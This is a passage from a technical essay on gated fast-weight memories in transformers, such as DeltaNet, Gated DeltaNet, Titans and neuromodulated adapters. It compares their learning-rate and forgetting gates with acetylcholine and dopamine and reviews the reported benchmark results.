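The softmax makes the larger store useful because it lets a transformer pick one entry out of many thousands. If two keys score 6 and 3, the value with the higher score counts twice as much without the softmax and about 20 times as much with it. But the transformer has to compare each new query with every stored key, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length, whereas with W it grows only in proportion to the length.

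A standard transformer has no learned gate on what it writes to memory. It stores every token, and an entry leaves only when it falls outside the context limit. Training can make some entries harmless, for example by giving them values close to zero, but they still take up space. The softmax controls how much each entry contributes to the current output but doesn't change what is stored. The plain fast weight version has no separate gate either, and this does more damage there because all the entries share one matrix.

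### Writing only the difference

Suppose the network stores the same key and value twice. The additive rule puts the outer product into W both times, and the key now retrieves twice the right value. The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, avoids this by checking what the memory already returns:

new W = old W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

Here Wk is the value that the memory currently returns for the key k, v is the new value to store, and η is the fraction of the difference between them to write. If the key has length 1, the memory then returns (1 − η) times the old value plus η times the new one, so with η = 1 the new value replaces the old. If the memory already returns v, the update changes nothing, whatever η is.

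DeltaNet, a 2021 design, uses this rule and computes a new η from every token. Each write is one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between v and Wk, so the network trains W as it reads. Irie and Gershman connect this to mesa-optimisation, the AI safety term for a trained model itself optimising some objective. DeltaNet's inner objective is known because its designers specified it, and the outer training loop determines only the keys, the values and the rates.

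The delta rule also makes new kinds of computation possible, such as tracking whether a symbol has appeared an odd or even number of times. Some versions let η go up to 2. With η = 2 and v = 0, a write flips the sign of the stored value, so a network that makes this write each time the symbol appears can use the sign to tell odd from even. Irie and Gershman report that designs whose memory can only accumulate or fade fail at this task.

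### A second gate for forgetting

The delta rule corrects one association at a time. When a text changes subject, everything that W holds about the old subject stays until later writes happen to overwrite it. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a gate λ that shrinks the whole memory before each write:

new W = λW + η(v − λWk)kᵀ

Both gates lie between 0 and 1. With a memory of a single number, W = 0.6, and a token whose key and value are both 1, the rule gives:

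| λ (how much to keep) | η (how much to write) | Calculation | New W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.54 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.54) | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 + 0 | 0.54 |

The last row is forgetting without writing. In the networks of Duan and colleagues, one rate controlled both.

In a full matrix, η affects only what the memory returns for the current key and similar keys, while λ affects everything stored. Small departures of λ from 1 compound. If λ is 0.99 at every token, half of an old memory is gone after 69 tokens. If it is 0.999, 37 per cent is left after 1,000. The memory can carry a fact through a long document only if λ stays extremely close to 1 for most tokens, and a single token with λ near 0 can erase the whole memory.

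A layer usually has several such memories side by side, called heads, each with its own λ and η. The slow weights compute both gates from the token's representation at that layer, not from the current contents of W. Yang and colleagues explain that the forget gate in an LSTM depended on the network's previous state, and that newer designs dropped this dependence so that they can process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, which *Backpropamine* cannot do.

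The drawback is that η cannot respond directly to the memory's error on the current token. The difference v − λWk partly compensates by shrinking the write when the memory is nearly right. A layer's input also includes what earlier layers have read from their own memories, so the gates can depend on stored content indirectly.

### What the two gates add

To test the delta rule and λ separately, Yang and colleagues hid a single fact in a long text and asked for it at the end. They compared three models, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same data. DeltaNet has the delta rule but no λ. Mamba2 has a λ computed from each token, but it adds new outer products without first checking the memory. Gated DeltaNet has both the delta rule and λ. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for texts of about 4,000 tokens.

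| What the text hides | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey in repetitive filler | 99.0 | 65.4 | 91.4 |
| A number in real essays | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| A long random identifier in real essays | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet does best when the text is repetitive filler, because there is little else to store and forgetting can only do harm. It mostly fails when the text is real essays, which fill the memory with competing material that it has no way to clear. Gated DeltaNet does best on the essays, but it got only 29.6 per cent right on the number test when the text was twice as long, and all three models failed on long identifiers most of the time.

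These comparisons show that forgetting helps, but they don't isolate the benefit of computing the forgetting rate from each token. The nearest evidence comes from RetNet, which uses the same additive rule as Mamba2 but keeps λ constant. In the same study, RetNet had a perplexity of 19.08 on Wikipedia text and averaged 22.9 per cent on six retrieval tasks, while Mamba2 had a perplexity of 16.56 and averaged 29.8 per cent. The two models differ in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the gate. Irie and Gershman also mention unpublished experiments in which forgetting made networks worse at certain games.

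Even with both gates, a fixed-size matrix is worse at exact recall than keeping every earlier token in memory. On the six retrieval tasks, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6 per cent and an ordinary transformer averaged 37.0 per cent. A hybrid that alternated gated delta layers with attention over the most recent 2,000 tokens averaged 39.0 per cent.

### Open models that use these layers

Developers of large models have adopted the hybrid approach. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Next, which VentureBeat's *DeepSeek, who?* describes as the team's first departure from its Qwen3 design. It has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*. The attention layers also have a gate, but it scales their output and does not affect what they store.

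Qwen3-Next was weak evidence for the method. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, notes that with 80 billion parameters it did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 32B, though it was trained on less than half as much text. Better evidence came in February 2026 with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and downloadable weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, quotes the team as saying it uses Gated Delta Networks, and Marie takes its results as proof that the layers work at scale. The hosting company Vultr lists the same combination for a model in the later Qwen3.8 series with 2.4 trillion parameters and 92 layers.

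The Kimi models from Moonshot AI use a closely related method, Kimi Delta Attention, which gives each channel of the key its own λ. According to Kimi, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. Moonshot released the weights in July 2026. According to its release notice, in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, K3 has the same ratio of three delta layers to one attention layer. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear.

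The main attraction of delta layers is that they need less memory for long texts. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, one attention head has to store 256 million numbers to cover a million tokens, while a delta head stores 16,384 at any length. By the definition in the first section, the Qwen and Kimi hybrids gate their own weight changes in about three quarters of their layers, although the companies did not set out to build networks that regulate their own learning.

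### Titans and learning from surprise

A single matrix can only store a linear relation between keys and values. In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) replaced the matrix with a small network, which can have several layers, and trained it by gradient descent while the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key and a value, and the error is the squared distance between the value and the memory's output for the key. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this error with respect to the memory's weights "surprise". In the one-number example, with W = 0.6, the gradient is 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8. If W were already 1, it would be zero.

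The update has two steps:

new momentum = carry-over × old momentum − step size × gradient

new memory weights = (1 − forgetting rate) × old memory weights + new momentum

In Titans, the slow weights compute three gates from each token: the carry-over, the step size and the forgetting rate. With a single-layer memory and a carry-over of zero, the update is almost the same as Gated DeltaNet's.

Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because people often remember a whole stretch of time after a surprising event, including the unsurprising parts. But each token enters the momentum only through its own gradient, so momentum mainly keeps writing the surprising token and does little to store the tokens after it. The model could store these later tokens better by learning to raise the step size after a surprise. Momentum also resembles an eligibility trace, but it changes the memory at every step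 rather than only when a gate opens.

"Surprise" here also has a narrow meaning, the error in recalling a value that the network itself computed. An unexpected word does not necessarily produce a large error, and the error does not depend on reward.

The largest models in the study had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. At that size, the memory alone had a perplexity of 20.04 on Wikipedia text, compared with 21.18 for Gated DeltaNet and 25.21 for a transformer. The best version that combined the memory with attention reached 18.61. In the hardest of three needle tests with 16,000 tokens, the memory alone found 80.6 per cent of the hidden facts, and a version with attention found 95.2 per cent. DeltaNet and Mamba2 found none, but this test did not include Gated DeltaNet, the closest rival.

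Behrouz and colleagues also report that Titans can handle more than two million tokens, and that a small version beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a test that requires reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents. They fine-tuned the small version for the test but not GPT-4, so the comparison is better evidence about the memory than about general ability.

Removing forgetting raised perplexity from 27.01 to 29.04, the largest increase in the paper's ablations, and cut accuracy on long texts from 92.7 to 85.6 per cent. Removing momentum was almost as harmful. The test again compares forgetting with no forgetting, and a fixed forgetting rate might have recovered part of the loss.

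Google did not publish code with the paper, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built a small version. Adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone. On film recommendations, for instance, it raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, though an established method scored 0.45. In another experiment, they froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from news articles. Accuracy barely changed over 50 passes through the text, then slowly declined. They suspect that the frozen layers, which compute the keys and values, no longer suited the memory as it changed. Their models are too small to overturn Google's results, but the experiment suggests that a memory that helps within one text may not be able to build up lasting knowledge.

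Memories of this kind are still more experimental than gated delta layers. Google has since developed Hope, whose memory can also change parts of its own update rule, but much of the 2026 work uses models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

### What the outer loop rewards

The update rule determines how a memory can change, but what the memory stores also depends on the outer loop, which normally trains the model to predict the next token. Most tokens are easy to predict from the few before them, so a fact that matters only 5,000 tokens later adds very little to the training signal. A gate that gradually erases such facts may barely increase the training loss.

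Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, tried to change this without altering the update rule. They gave already trained models event logs from simulated text adventures in which, for example, someone puts a key in the pantry and later moves it to the bedroom. They asked where the key was after at least 4,096 more tokens and 16 other changes to the world. The right answer was always the latest one, so the memory had to keep facts that still applied and revise those that didn't. They put each question to a temporary copy of the model's state, which kept the answer out of the main text.

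Kim and Kothari compared this with further training on the same logs without questions. LaCT, a design with a nonlinear memory, improved from 25.6 to 31.1 per cent on BABILong. DeltaNet improved from 21.2 to 22.5 per cent, which could be chance, and more clearly on a needle test, from 80.2 to 83.5 per cent. No comparison group got its questions straight away, so some of the gain may come from practice at answering questions, as Kim and Kothari acknowledge.

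Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, rewarded whole continuations. At points where the model was uncertain, they had it generate several tokens and scored how closely its internal activity matched the activity produced by the real text. Average scores on two question-answering tasks were 8.5 per cent higher for LaCT and 20.3 per cent higher for DeltaNet than after ordinary further training, but the scores were low, so each gain was little more than one percentage point.

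A designer can also change what each write contains. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) turned weight matrices in released models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, into fast weights. After some further training, each write linked the activity at one position to the model's internal state at the next. This raised scores on long-context tests by 2.9 to 4.1 points across four models. Storing a blend of several neighbouring positions scored at least five points lower. The step size was constant, so the gains did not come from a learned gate. The software restored the original weights after every answer.

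### Is η a kind of acetylcholine?

In Doya's scheme, acetylcholine sets the learning rate, and η does the same for a delta layer. The error determines the direction of each change, so acetylcholine and η cannot reverse it while they stay within their usual ranges.

But each η applies to only one head in one layer, whereas acetylcholine reaches large regions of the brain at once. A model with 45 delta layers of 32 heads each would compute 1,440 learning rates for every token, and some could be near 0 while others were near 1. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives each channel of the value its own rate. These designs have no single signal that raises learning rates across the whole model, although many heads could respond to the same feature of a text.

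They also developed under different pressures. Evolution shaped the acetylcholine system in animals that had to find food and avoid danger. The outer loop shapes η to predict text better, so a high η is good whenever it lowers the prediction error, and an event's importance matters only to the extent that later text depends on it.

The largest difference is how long the changes last. W normally starts at zero for each new text, and the software discards it afterwards unless someone saves it. The memories that acetylcholine helps to form can last for years. In that respect η is closer to a control on short-term memory, and a bad setting normally does harm only within a single context.

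### Convergence or notation?

Irie and Gershman see the resemblance as a possible convergence between natural and artificial intelligence, and they sketch a proposal, which they call speculative, for how a brain might implement fast weights. The strength of a connection would correspond to its AMPA receptors, which carry fast signals between neurons and can change within seconds. The value would correspond to calcium in the receiving neuron, which enters mainly through NMDA receptors. The subtraction in the delta rule would act as a threshold set by recent activity. Calcium above the threshold would strengthen the connection, and calcium below it would weaken it. Older models of synapses contain such a threshold. The natural decay of synaptic changes, which also depends on activity, would correspond to λ.

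Behavioural evidence offers some support too. The delta rule has the same form as the learning rule that Schultz and colleagues matched to dopamine. Like the rats that ignored a sound added to a familiar light, a delta layer learns nothing about a new key that arrives together with one that already retrieves the right value. Brains and language models also both receive more than they can store, and a rule that corrects errors and clears old material is a good way for either to handle this.

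The two lines of development were not independent, so their similarity is not convergence. Engineers have used the delta rule since 1960, and psychologists have used the same mathematics to describe animal learning. Behrouz and colleagues say that human memory inspired their use of surprise, so some of the similarity is deliberate.

A more basic objection is that W may be a weight in name only. Irie and Gershman point out that a fast weight network is a recurrent network whose state is a matrix. Written out as one long list, that matrix looks like ordinary activity. λ then does what the forget gate of an LSTM does, and an LSTM is not usually described as changing its own synapses. The first section's test of clearing the stored activity can't settle the matter, because the result depends on whether the experimenter counts W as activity and clears it too.

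W can reasonably be called a weight matrix because it multiplies an incoming signal and changes by a recognised learning rule. But the equations and outputs are the same under either name, so calling W a weight matrix is not evidence for a claim about brains. Such a claim would require η to behave like acetylcholine in ways that the equation does not already guarantee. One could test this by giving a trained model texts in which a cue fails at a known rate and recording η in every head. Yu and Dayan's account links acetylcholine to a cue's known unreliability, so a counterpart in the model should follow the failure rate even when the individual tokens stay the same.

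## Can a transformer be given something like dopamine or acetylcholine?

Engineers arrived at the gates in Gated DeltaNet and Titans while looking for better ways to handle long texts. Other researchers have started from the biology and added a neuromodulator-like gate to a transformer. Their gates so far are closer to acetylcholine than to dopamine. A model can set a learning rate from its own activity, but a dopamine-like signal also needs information about outcomes.

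### Plastic feed-forward layers

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, Chaudhary (2025) added fast weights to the trained weights in the feed-forward layers of a small transformer. The fast weights start at zero in each sequence and change after every token. They follow the rule that Duan and colleagues used in recurrent networks, in which the network sets its own learning rate, η, between 0 and 0.2. Along with its answer, the transformer outputs a signal that determines η, which is the same for all the layers with fast weights.

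Chaudhary compared both the Hebbian and the gradient-based update with a plain transformer on Duan and colleagues' tasks. The two image tests have five classes, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20.

| Task and measure | No plasticity | Hebbian rule | Gradient-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (photographs), accuracy | 0.289 ± 0.028 | 0.319 ± 0.017 | 0.274 ± 0.038 |
| Omniglot (characters), accuracy | 0.192 ± 0.020 | 0.237 ± 0.028 | 0.201 ± 0.012 |
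| Copying after a delay, accuracy | 0.721 ± 0.025 | 0.727 ± 0.007 | 0.745 ± 0.011 |
| Cue and reward, error | 0.053 ± 0.020 | 0.065 ± 0.036 | 0.064 ± 0.020 |
| Inferring a function, error | 1.997 ± 0.266 | 1.546 ± 0.064 | 1.589 ± 0.038 |

These results are weak evidence because each is an average over only three training runs from different random starting points (seeds). The number after the ± sign is the standard deviation. With so few runs, a difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to pass the usual significance test. The Hebbian rule's gain over the plain model falls short of this on both datasets, at about 1.6 standard errors on CIFAR-FS and 2.3 on Omniglot.

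The models were also barely trained. Training lasted 100 episodes for copying, 400 for CIFAR-FS and 750 for inferring a function, whereas ANML's outer loop ran for 20,000 rounds. On Omniglot, the plain transformer and the gradient-based version still performed at chance. Even without plasticity, Duan and colleagues' recurrent network did much better on CIFAR-FS than the best plastic transformer. Longer training might increase the transformer's gain from plasticity or remove it.

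The clearest gain is in inferring a function, where both rules cut the error by at least a fifth, though the plain model's three runs varied widely. The plain model had the lowest average error on cue and reward, but the margin was well within the spread between runs. It seems more likely that attention already handles this task, since it can look back at each pair directly, than that the associations are few enough for the static weights to hold, as Chaudhary suggests. The pairs are new in every episode, so the static weights can't store them. If attention is enough, fast weights have less to add to a transformer than to a simple recurrent network.

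### A gate that looked almost shut

Chaudhary also recorded η. In the copying task, it averaged 0.00043 under the Hebbian rule and 0.084 under the gradient-based rule, about 200 times as much. The gap was similar in the other tasks. In Chaudhary's interpretation, the Hebbian gate opens in short bursts around the labelled examples, while the gradient-based gate stays open throughout.

The formula for η allows a duller explanation:

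η = 0.2 × (a number between 0 and 1 from the network) × min(1, 1 / size of the proposed update)

The last factor limits the size of each step. If the network outputs 0.5 and the proposed update has a size of 230, η comes out at 0.1 / 230, or 0.00043, even if the network hasn't learned to close the gate. A Hebbian update can easily be that large because it multiplies every activity entering a layer by every activity leaving it. The fast weights also ended up about 300 times larger under the Hebbian rule, so the gate that looked almost shut was letting through more weight change. The published curves plot η by training epoch, so they can't show bursts within an episode.

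The ablation doesn't settle the matter either. When Chaudhary set the maximum rate to zero, accuracy on CIFAR-FS fell to 0.296, about the same as the plain model's. But η multiplies every write, so this switched off all plasticity. Replacing η with a constant, as Duan and colleagues did, would have tested the gate.

Training can make a gate open rarely. *AURA* (2026) describes a robot memory whose gate allows or blocks each write, based partly on how badly the memory predicted the latest camera frame. Training penalises the gate only when it opens on more than a set share of steps, 15 per cent by default.

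### An error-driven gate for a frozen model

In *Neuromodulated Delta Adapters*, Zhang and Deng (2026) put fast weights inside adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a model whose own weights stay fixed. They tested these adapters in the translation model mBART-50 and the language model OPT-1.3B.

Each adapter compresses the model's activity at the current token to a key of 64 numbers. The fast weights, a grid of 64 × 64, return a value for that key. A fixed part of the adapter computes the value they should have returned, and the difference is the error. A small trained network reads the token's activity and this error, and outputs 64 gate values between 0 and 1, one for each row of the grid:

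new fast weights = old fast weights + β × gate × error × key

This is a delta rule with a gate that responds to the memory's current error, which the gates in Gated DeltaNet can't do directly. The error is still internal, though, because it measures how far the memory missed a target the adapter itself produced, and doesn't depend on how good the translation was.

Zhang and Deng scored translations from English using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The adapter scored 33.5 for German, 22.4 for Chinese and 17.4 for Yoruba, compared with 33.1, 21.5 and 16.5 for LoRA, a standard kind of adapter with fixed weights. The next-best method, a Hebbian memory limited to recent tokens, scored 0.3 to 0.6 points below the new adapter. Zhang and Deng don't report how much the scores vary between runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

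The gains were larger on whole books. After 8,000 tokens, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 43.9 on its own, 40.8 with the limited Hebbian memory and 36.9 with the gated adapter. The adapter also recalled 94 per cent of definitions planted in the text, compared with 21 per cent for the Hebbian memory and none for the plain model. The plain model could not have recalled them, because it could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. The result shows that the adapter's memory works, but not what the gate contributed, because the comparison did not include an ungated delta memory.

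The ablations test the gate more directly. On translation into Hausa, the full adapter scored 14.1. With a gate that received only the error, it scored 13.8, and with one that received only the token's activity, 13.2. The error therefore seems to be the more useful input, although these are single figures on one language.

### What the stability proof covers

Zhang and Deng argue that their gate keeps the fast weights from growing without limit. For a repeated key and target, each row's error changes by a fixed factor at every write:

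new error = (1 − β × gate × squared length of key) × old error

The error shrinks as long as the product inside the brackets stays between 0 and 2. With β = 0.05 and a squared key length of 50, a gate of 1 gives a factor of −1.5, so every write overshoots and makes the error larger. A gate of 0.5 gives −0.25, so each write reduces the error to a quarter of its previous size.

A gate can therefore keep the memory stable, but only if it learns during training to close for long keys, because the formula doesn't force it to. Scaling every key to length 1 would also keep the memory stable, without a gate. Zhang and Deng also cap the overall size of the fast weights, and without the cap the numbers occasionally overflowed. They describe the gate as opening for confident mistakes, but their stability argument has it closing when the error jumps, and they report no measurements of the gate that would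 show which it does.

Zhang and Deng's ablations conflict on whether the gate is essential. The adapter diverged when they fixed the gate at 1, but they list a version with no gate as stable, though slow to converge. By their own equation, these two versions are the same model. The delta rule may do more for stability than the gate. *Federated Nested Learning* (2026) reports that, in a similar memory, replacing the delta rule with a Hebbian one raised perplexity from 29.8 to 1,576, while removing a learned gate on the memory's output raised it to 349.

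Even a sound proof of this kind shows only that the numbers in the fast weights stay within a certain size. The memory can still store something false or harmful.

### Choosing what to write

Better evidence that selective writing helps comes from *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), although its gate isn't modeled on biology and has no trained parameters. *Select-TTT* builds on *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), which uses one existing matrix in some of a model's feed-forward layers as fast weights. *In-Place Test-Time Training* processes text in chunks and writes every chunk with the same strength. *Select-TTT* multiplies the strength of each write by the chunk's relevance to the user's question, measured by how much probability the model's activity on that chunk gives to the words of the question.

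On 500 questions about chat histories of around 115,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 33.4 per cent correctly with no writes, 33.6 per cent with uniform writes and 37.4 per cent with the relevance gate. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the figures were 27.2, 25.4 and 28.8 per cent. The uniform and gated conditions used the same trained model, so comparing them isolates the gate's effect.

A separate experiment used the known locations of the answers. Strengthening the writes for chunks that held the answer raised Llama's accuracy from 33.6 to 37.8 per cent, while strengthening the writes for the other chunks lowered it from 34.8 to 29.6 per cent. The harm from irrelevant writes is a good reason to have a gate.

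A gate that is too confident can do more damage than uniform writing. The chunk that the relevance measure ranked highest contained the answer only 20 per cent of the time, so Wu and colleagues write every chunk at least a little and cap the strength of any single write. Without these safeguards, accuracy fell to 23.0 per cent, far below that of the model with no writes.

### Should a model write while it is thinking?

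Some models run the same layers several times on their internal state before they answer, with more rounds for harder inputs. Researchers call this pondering. In *Memoir*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) asked whether each round should also write to the fast weights that the next round reads.

They built two versions of a tiny model with 81,738 parameters. One wrote to memory in every round of pondering, while the other only read from memory during pondering and wrote to it afterwards. The models had to recall values stored under keys that resembled one another. After 240 training steps, the version that wrote while pondering recalled 52.0 per cent of the values and the read-only version 65.6 per cent. The read-only version recalled more in 10 of 12 pairs of runs that started from identical weights. In a longer experiment of 960 steps, both versions recalled everything.

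So writing while pondering slowed learning on this task without lowering the final score, at least where the highest possible score was within reach. The timing of the writes may not have been the cause. As Jaber and Jaber point out, the version that wrote while pondering made about seven times as many writes, and similar keys make extra writes harmful whenever they happen. It wasn't compared with a model that saves up the same writes and applies them once, after pondering.

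A subtler failure that a reviewer had predicted didn't happen. The model includes a score for how coherent its internal state is, and the reviewer thought memory that changed during pondering might drift into agreement with whatever the model was currently computing, which would improve the score without improving the state. Instead, the gap between the scores for coherent and corrupted states grew during training and held.

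Memoir also separates memories by how long they should last. One set of fast weights can change on every pass, and a second changes more slowly through a smaller gate. Jaber and Jaber propose a "sleep" phase that would move what both sets have stored into the trained weights, but they haven't tested it.

### An outcome signal during use

A dopamine-like gate needs a signal that measures how well things went, and none of these transformers receives one during ordinary use. Next-token error can't fill this role because, although it is available while the model reads someone else's text, there is no correct next token to compare with when the model writes its own answer. The label "dopamine" can also mislead. *D-MEM* (2026), for instance, calls its memory dopamine-gated, but its gate scores the surprise and usefulness of information and controls an agent's stored notes, not its weights.

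Real outcomes tend to be sparse and late. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives an agent a single bit after each task, indicating whether a database's final state is correct. In a real deployment, the equivalent would be a customer confirming that a problem is solved or a reviewer approving the work. The agent learned from the benchmark's feedback with its weights frozen, and that feedback was always accurate.

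Users' reactions are less reliable. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) trained a small model on them and recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and learning nothing from unclear reactions. It also suggests learning from what users do, such as repeating a request or cancelling an order, but has not tested whether this works over long periods.

The gate would also need an expected outcome to subtract from the actual one, as in a reward prediction error. Language models may already compute something close to this. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) estimated how each paragraph of a model's reasoning changed the model's chance of reaching the right answer, by letting it finish the problem many times from each point. The paper found that less than 1 per cent of the numbers in the model's internal state were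 enough to predict those changes, and called these numbers "dopamine neurons".

When the three models tested used this signal to choose the best of four candidates for each next step, they answered 72.3 per cent of mathematics problems correctly, compared with 66.1 per cent when choosing at random and 67.3 per cent when using their own stated judgement. There is also some evidence that the models depend on related "value neurons", which track the expected outcome. Silencing 1 per cent of the numbers in one early layer at a time cut one model's accuracy from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across four layers, while silencing random numbers had little effect. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the numbers they silenced may just be unusually large.

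Xu and colleagues did not connect such a signal to a gate on weight changes, but a designer could. The signal is only the model's own estimate of its success, so if the model were confidently wrong, the signal would be positive and the gate would strengthen the mistake. The designer would still need outcomes from outside the model to correct the signal.

### Credit for earlier tokens

If the outcome signal arrives only after a 2,000-token answer, the gate has to act on activity that ended long before. A transformer could use the eligibility trace from the retroactive version of *Backpropamine* to accumulate proposed weight changes until the signal arrives. The trace's decay would have to suit the task. If the trace is multiplied by 0.99 at each token, almost nothing from the first token is left after 2,000 tokens, while at 0.999 about 14 per cent is left. Without decay, the tokens that decided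 the outcome get no more credit than the rest.

Reinforcement learning of language models already uses eligibility traces, but only during training, after which the weights stop changing. *GRPO-λ* (2025) uses a trace to weight each token's share of the credit. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) passes credit back only to tokens selected by how uncertain the model was when it produced them.

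Simple traces also leave out much of the credit. *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) points out that in recurrent networks these traces record a weight's direct effect on current activity but miss the effects that later activity carries forward. The same would happen with fast weights, where an early write changes what the model computes at every later token. Kim and Kothari capture these later effects, but only by backpropagating through them in the outer loop, which no longer runs when the model is in use.

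Delayed verdicts are also a problem for delta-rule memories, because each proposed write corrects the error that existed when the model computed that write. Other writes may have corrected the error by the time the verdict arrives, in which case applying the old write would overshoot.

### One signal for the whole model

Dopamine reaches many synapses at once, but most fast-weight designs for transformers keep each layer's memory separate. In *MoNe* (2026), a layer's memory update uses only that layer's activity.

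In *Universal Test-Time Training*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) let every layer read from and write to one shared memory, so an early layer can use what a late layer wrote during the previous chunk of text. On a test of retrieval from long texts, sharing raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points to 15.5 per cent in a model with 124 million parameters, and by 2.1 points to 27.9 per cent in one with 760 million. Blocking the routes between layers made the trained models worse. The layers communicate across the whole model, but they share the contents of a memory rather than a signal that controls when all of them learn.

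Chaudhary's single η is closer to a broadcast, and sending one number to every layer takes almost no compute. But layers run in order, so a signal from the end of the model isn't ready until the earlier layers have finished with the token. Chaudhary's model avoids this timing problem by updating its weights only after it has produced its output.

### What the gate costs in training

A delta rule whose gate depends only on the token, as in Gated DeltaNet, keeps most of the speed of parallel training. Each write multiplies the old memory by one matrix and adds another. Neither matrix depends on what the memory contains, so software can combine many writes before computing the memory itself.

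That shortcut fails if the gate depends on the memory's error, as in Zhang and Deng's adapter. The size of each write then depends on the result of the write before it, so the steps have to run in order. Networks used as memories, like the one in Titans, have the same problem because their gradients depend on their current weights. The usual remedy computes all the gradients in a block of tokens from the weights at the start of the block, which is faster but ignores whatever the memory learned within the block.

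*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a guess at all the gradients in a text and improves it in a few parallel passes. With two passes, a 340-million-parameter model trained on 37,900 tokens a second, compared with 7,800 for the block method, both on eight processors. It also had a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than Gated DeltaNet, 25.5 against 26.6. But it trained at about a third of the speed of Gated DeltaNet and similar designs, and on longer documents its results drifted from those of exact step-by-step updates.

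The slowdown is smaller once the model is in use, since it generates text one token at a time anyway. Loo and colleagues found that their model then ran almost as fast as Gated DeltaNet, and Zhang and Deng put the delay from their adapters at about 5 per cent. A gate that changes only after each verdict might be easier to train than one that changes at every token. The fast weights would stay fixed between verdicts and only the trace would grow, so software could process the tokens of each answer in parallel.

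### What it costs to serve each user

If fast weights carry over from one conversation to the next, each user needs a separate copy. The six matrices that Wu and colleagues turn into fast weights in Llama-3.1-8B hold about 350 million numbers, or 700 megabytes at two bytes each. An eligibility trace of the same shape would double the memory. Zhang and Deng's 24 adapters hold only about 98,000 numbers, or 200 kilobytes, so a gate that learns about individual users is more practical with small adapters.

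The processor also has to switch weights between users. *User as Engram* (2026) measured this in a small model that stored 50 facts for each of 30 users. Loading a user's changes took 2.2 milliseconds and removing them took another 2.2, out of about 23 milliseconds for the whole request. Those changes affected only a few table entries, and swapping entire matrices would take longer. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) writes each user's preferences into separate fast weights, which it applies only at the last token, and uses the shared weights everywhere else.

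### The designs side by side

| Design | What the gate reads | How widely it acts | Does it reach back in time? | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Backpropamine*, retroactive version | The network's activity, with reward as an input | All plastic connections | Yes, through an eligibility trace | One episode |
| Levine and colleagues, one gate | The main network's activity and whether the answer was right | All plastic connections | Only to the choice just made | One episode |
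| Gated DeltaNet | The current token's activity | One head in one layer | No | One text |
| Chaudhary | The model's activity at the current token | All plastic layers | No | One sequence |
| Zhang and Deng | The token's activity and the memory's error | One row of one adapter | No | One document or book |
| Wu and colleagues | The match between a chunk and the user's question | One chunk's write in one layer | No, the question must be known before writing | One input |
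| Jaber and Jaber | The model's internal state | The fast weights of one layer | No | Until the software resets it |

Only the first two gates take an outcome as input, and both are in small networks that are not transformers. *Position Paper* (2026), which describes dopamine as a global teaching signal, calls neurotransmitters a missing dimension of artificial networks. This is overstated for acetylcholine, because Gated DeltaNet and Chaudhary's model already compute learning rates as they run, but it is fair for dopamine. *Backpropamine* combined reward, a broadcast and a trace in networks of about 200 neurons, but no transformer in the table has both a signal of success and a way to apply it to what the model did earlier.

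## Can a network's experience change the gate itself?

In most of the networks described so far, training sets the weights that compute the gate, which then stay fixed while the network runs. Experience can still change how such a gate responds to an input, because the gate often receives activity that has passed through plastic weights. In a few designs, the gate's own weights also change while the network runs.

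### What the gate receives and what computes it

The simplest gate depends only on the current input. In DeltaNet's first layer, a word gets the same learning rate η at the start of a text as ten thousand words later. In deeper layers η can differ, because the input there also depends on what the memories in earlier layers have stored.

*Backpropamine* and AutoHebb also have gates of this indirect kind. The gates have fixed weights, but they receive activity from a plastic network. Levine and colleagues mention that AutoHebb's control network could have plastic weights too, but they didn't use any.

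An experimenter can check whether a gate's own weights have changed by feeding the gate activity recorded earlier. If its weights are fixed, the gate outputs the same value as it did then, no matter how much the rest of the network has learned.

Fixed gate weights don't prevent feedback. Suppose the gate copies the activity of one unit, which has a single plastic weight of 0.5 and an input held at 1. With a basic learning rate of 0.2, the three-factor rule gives:

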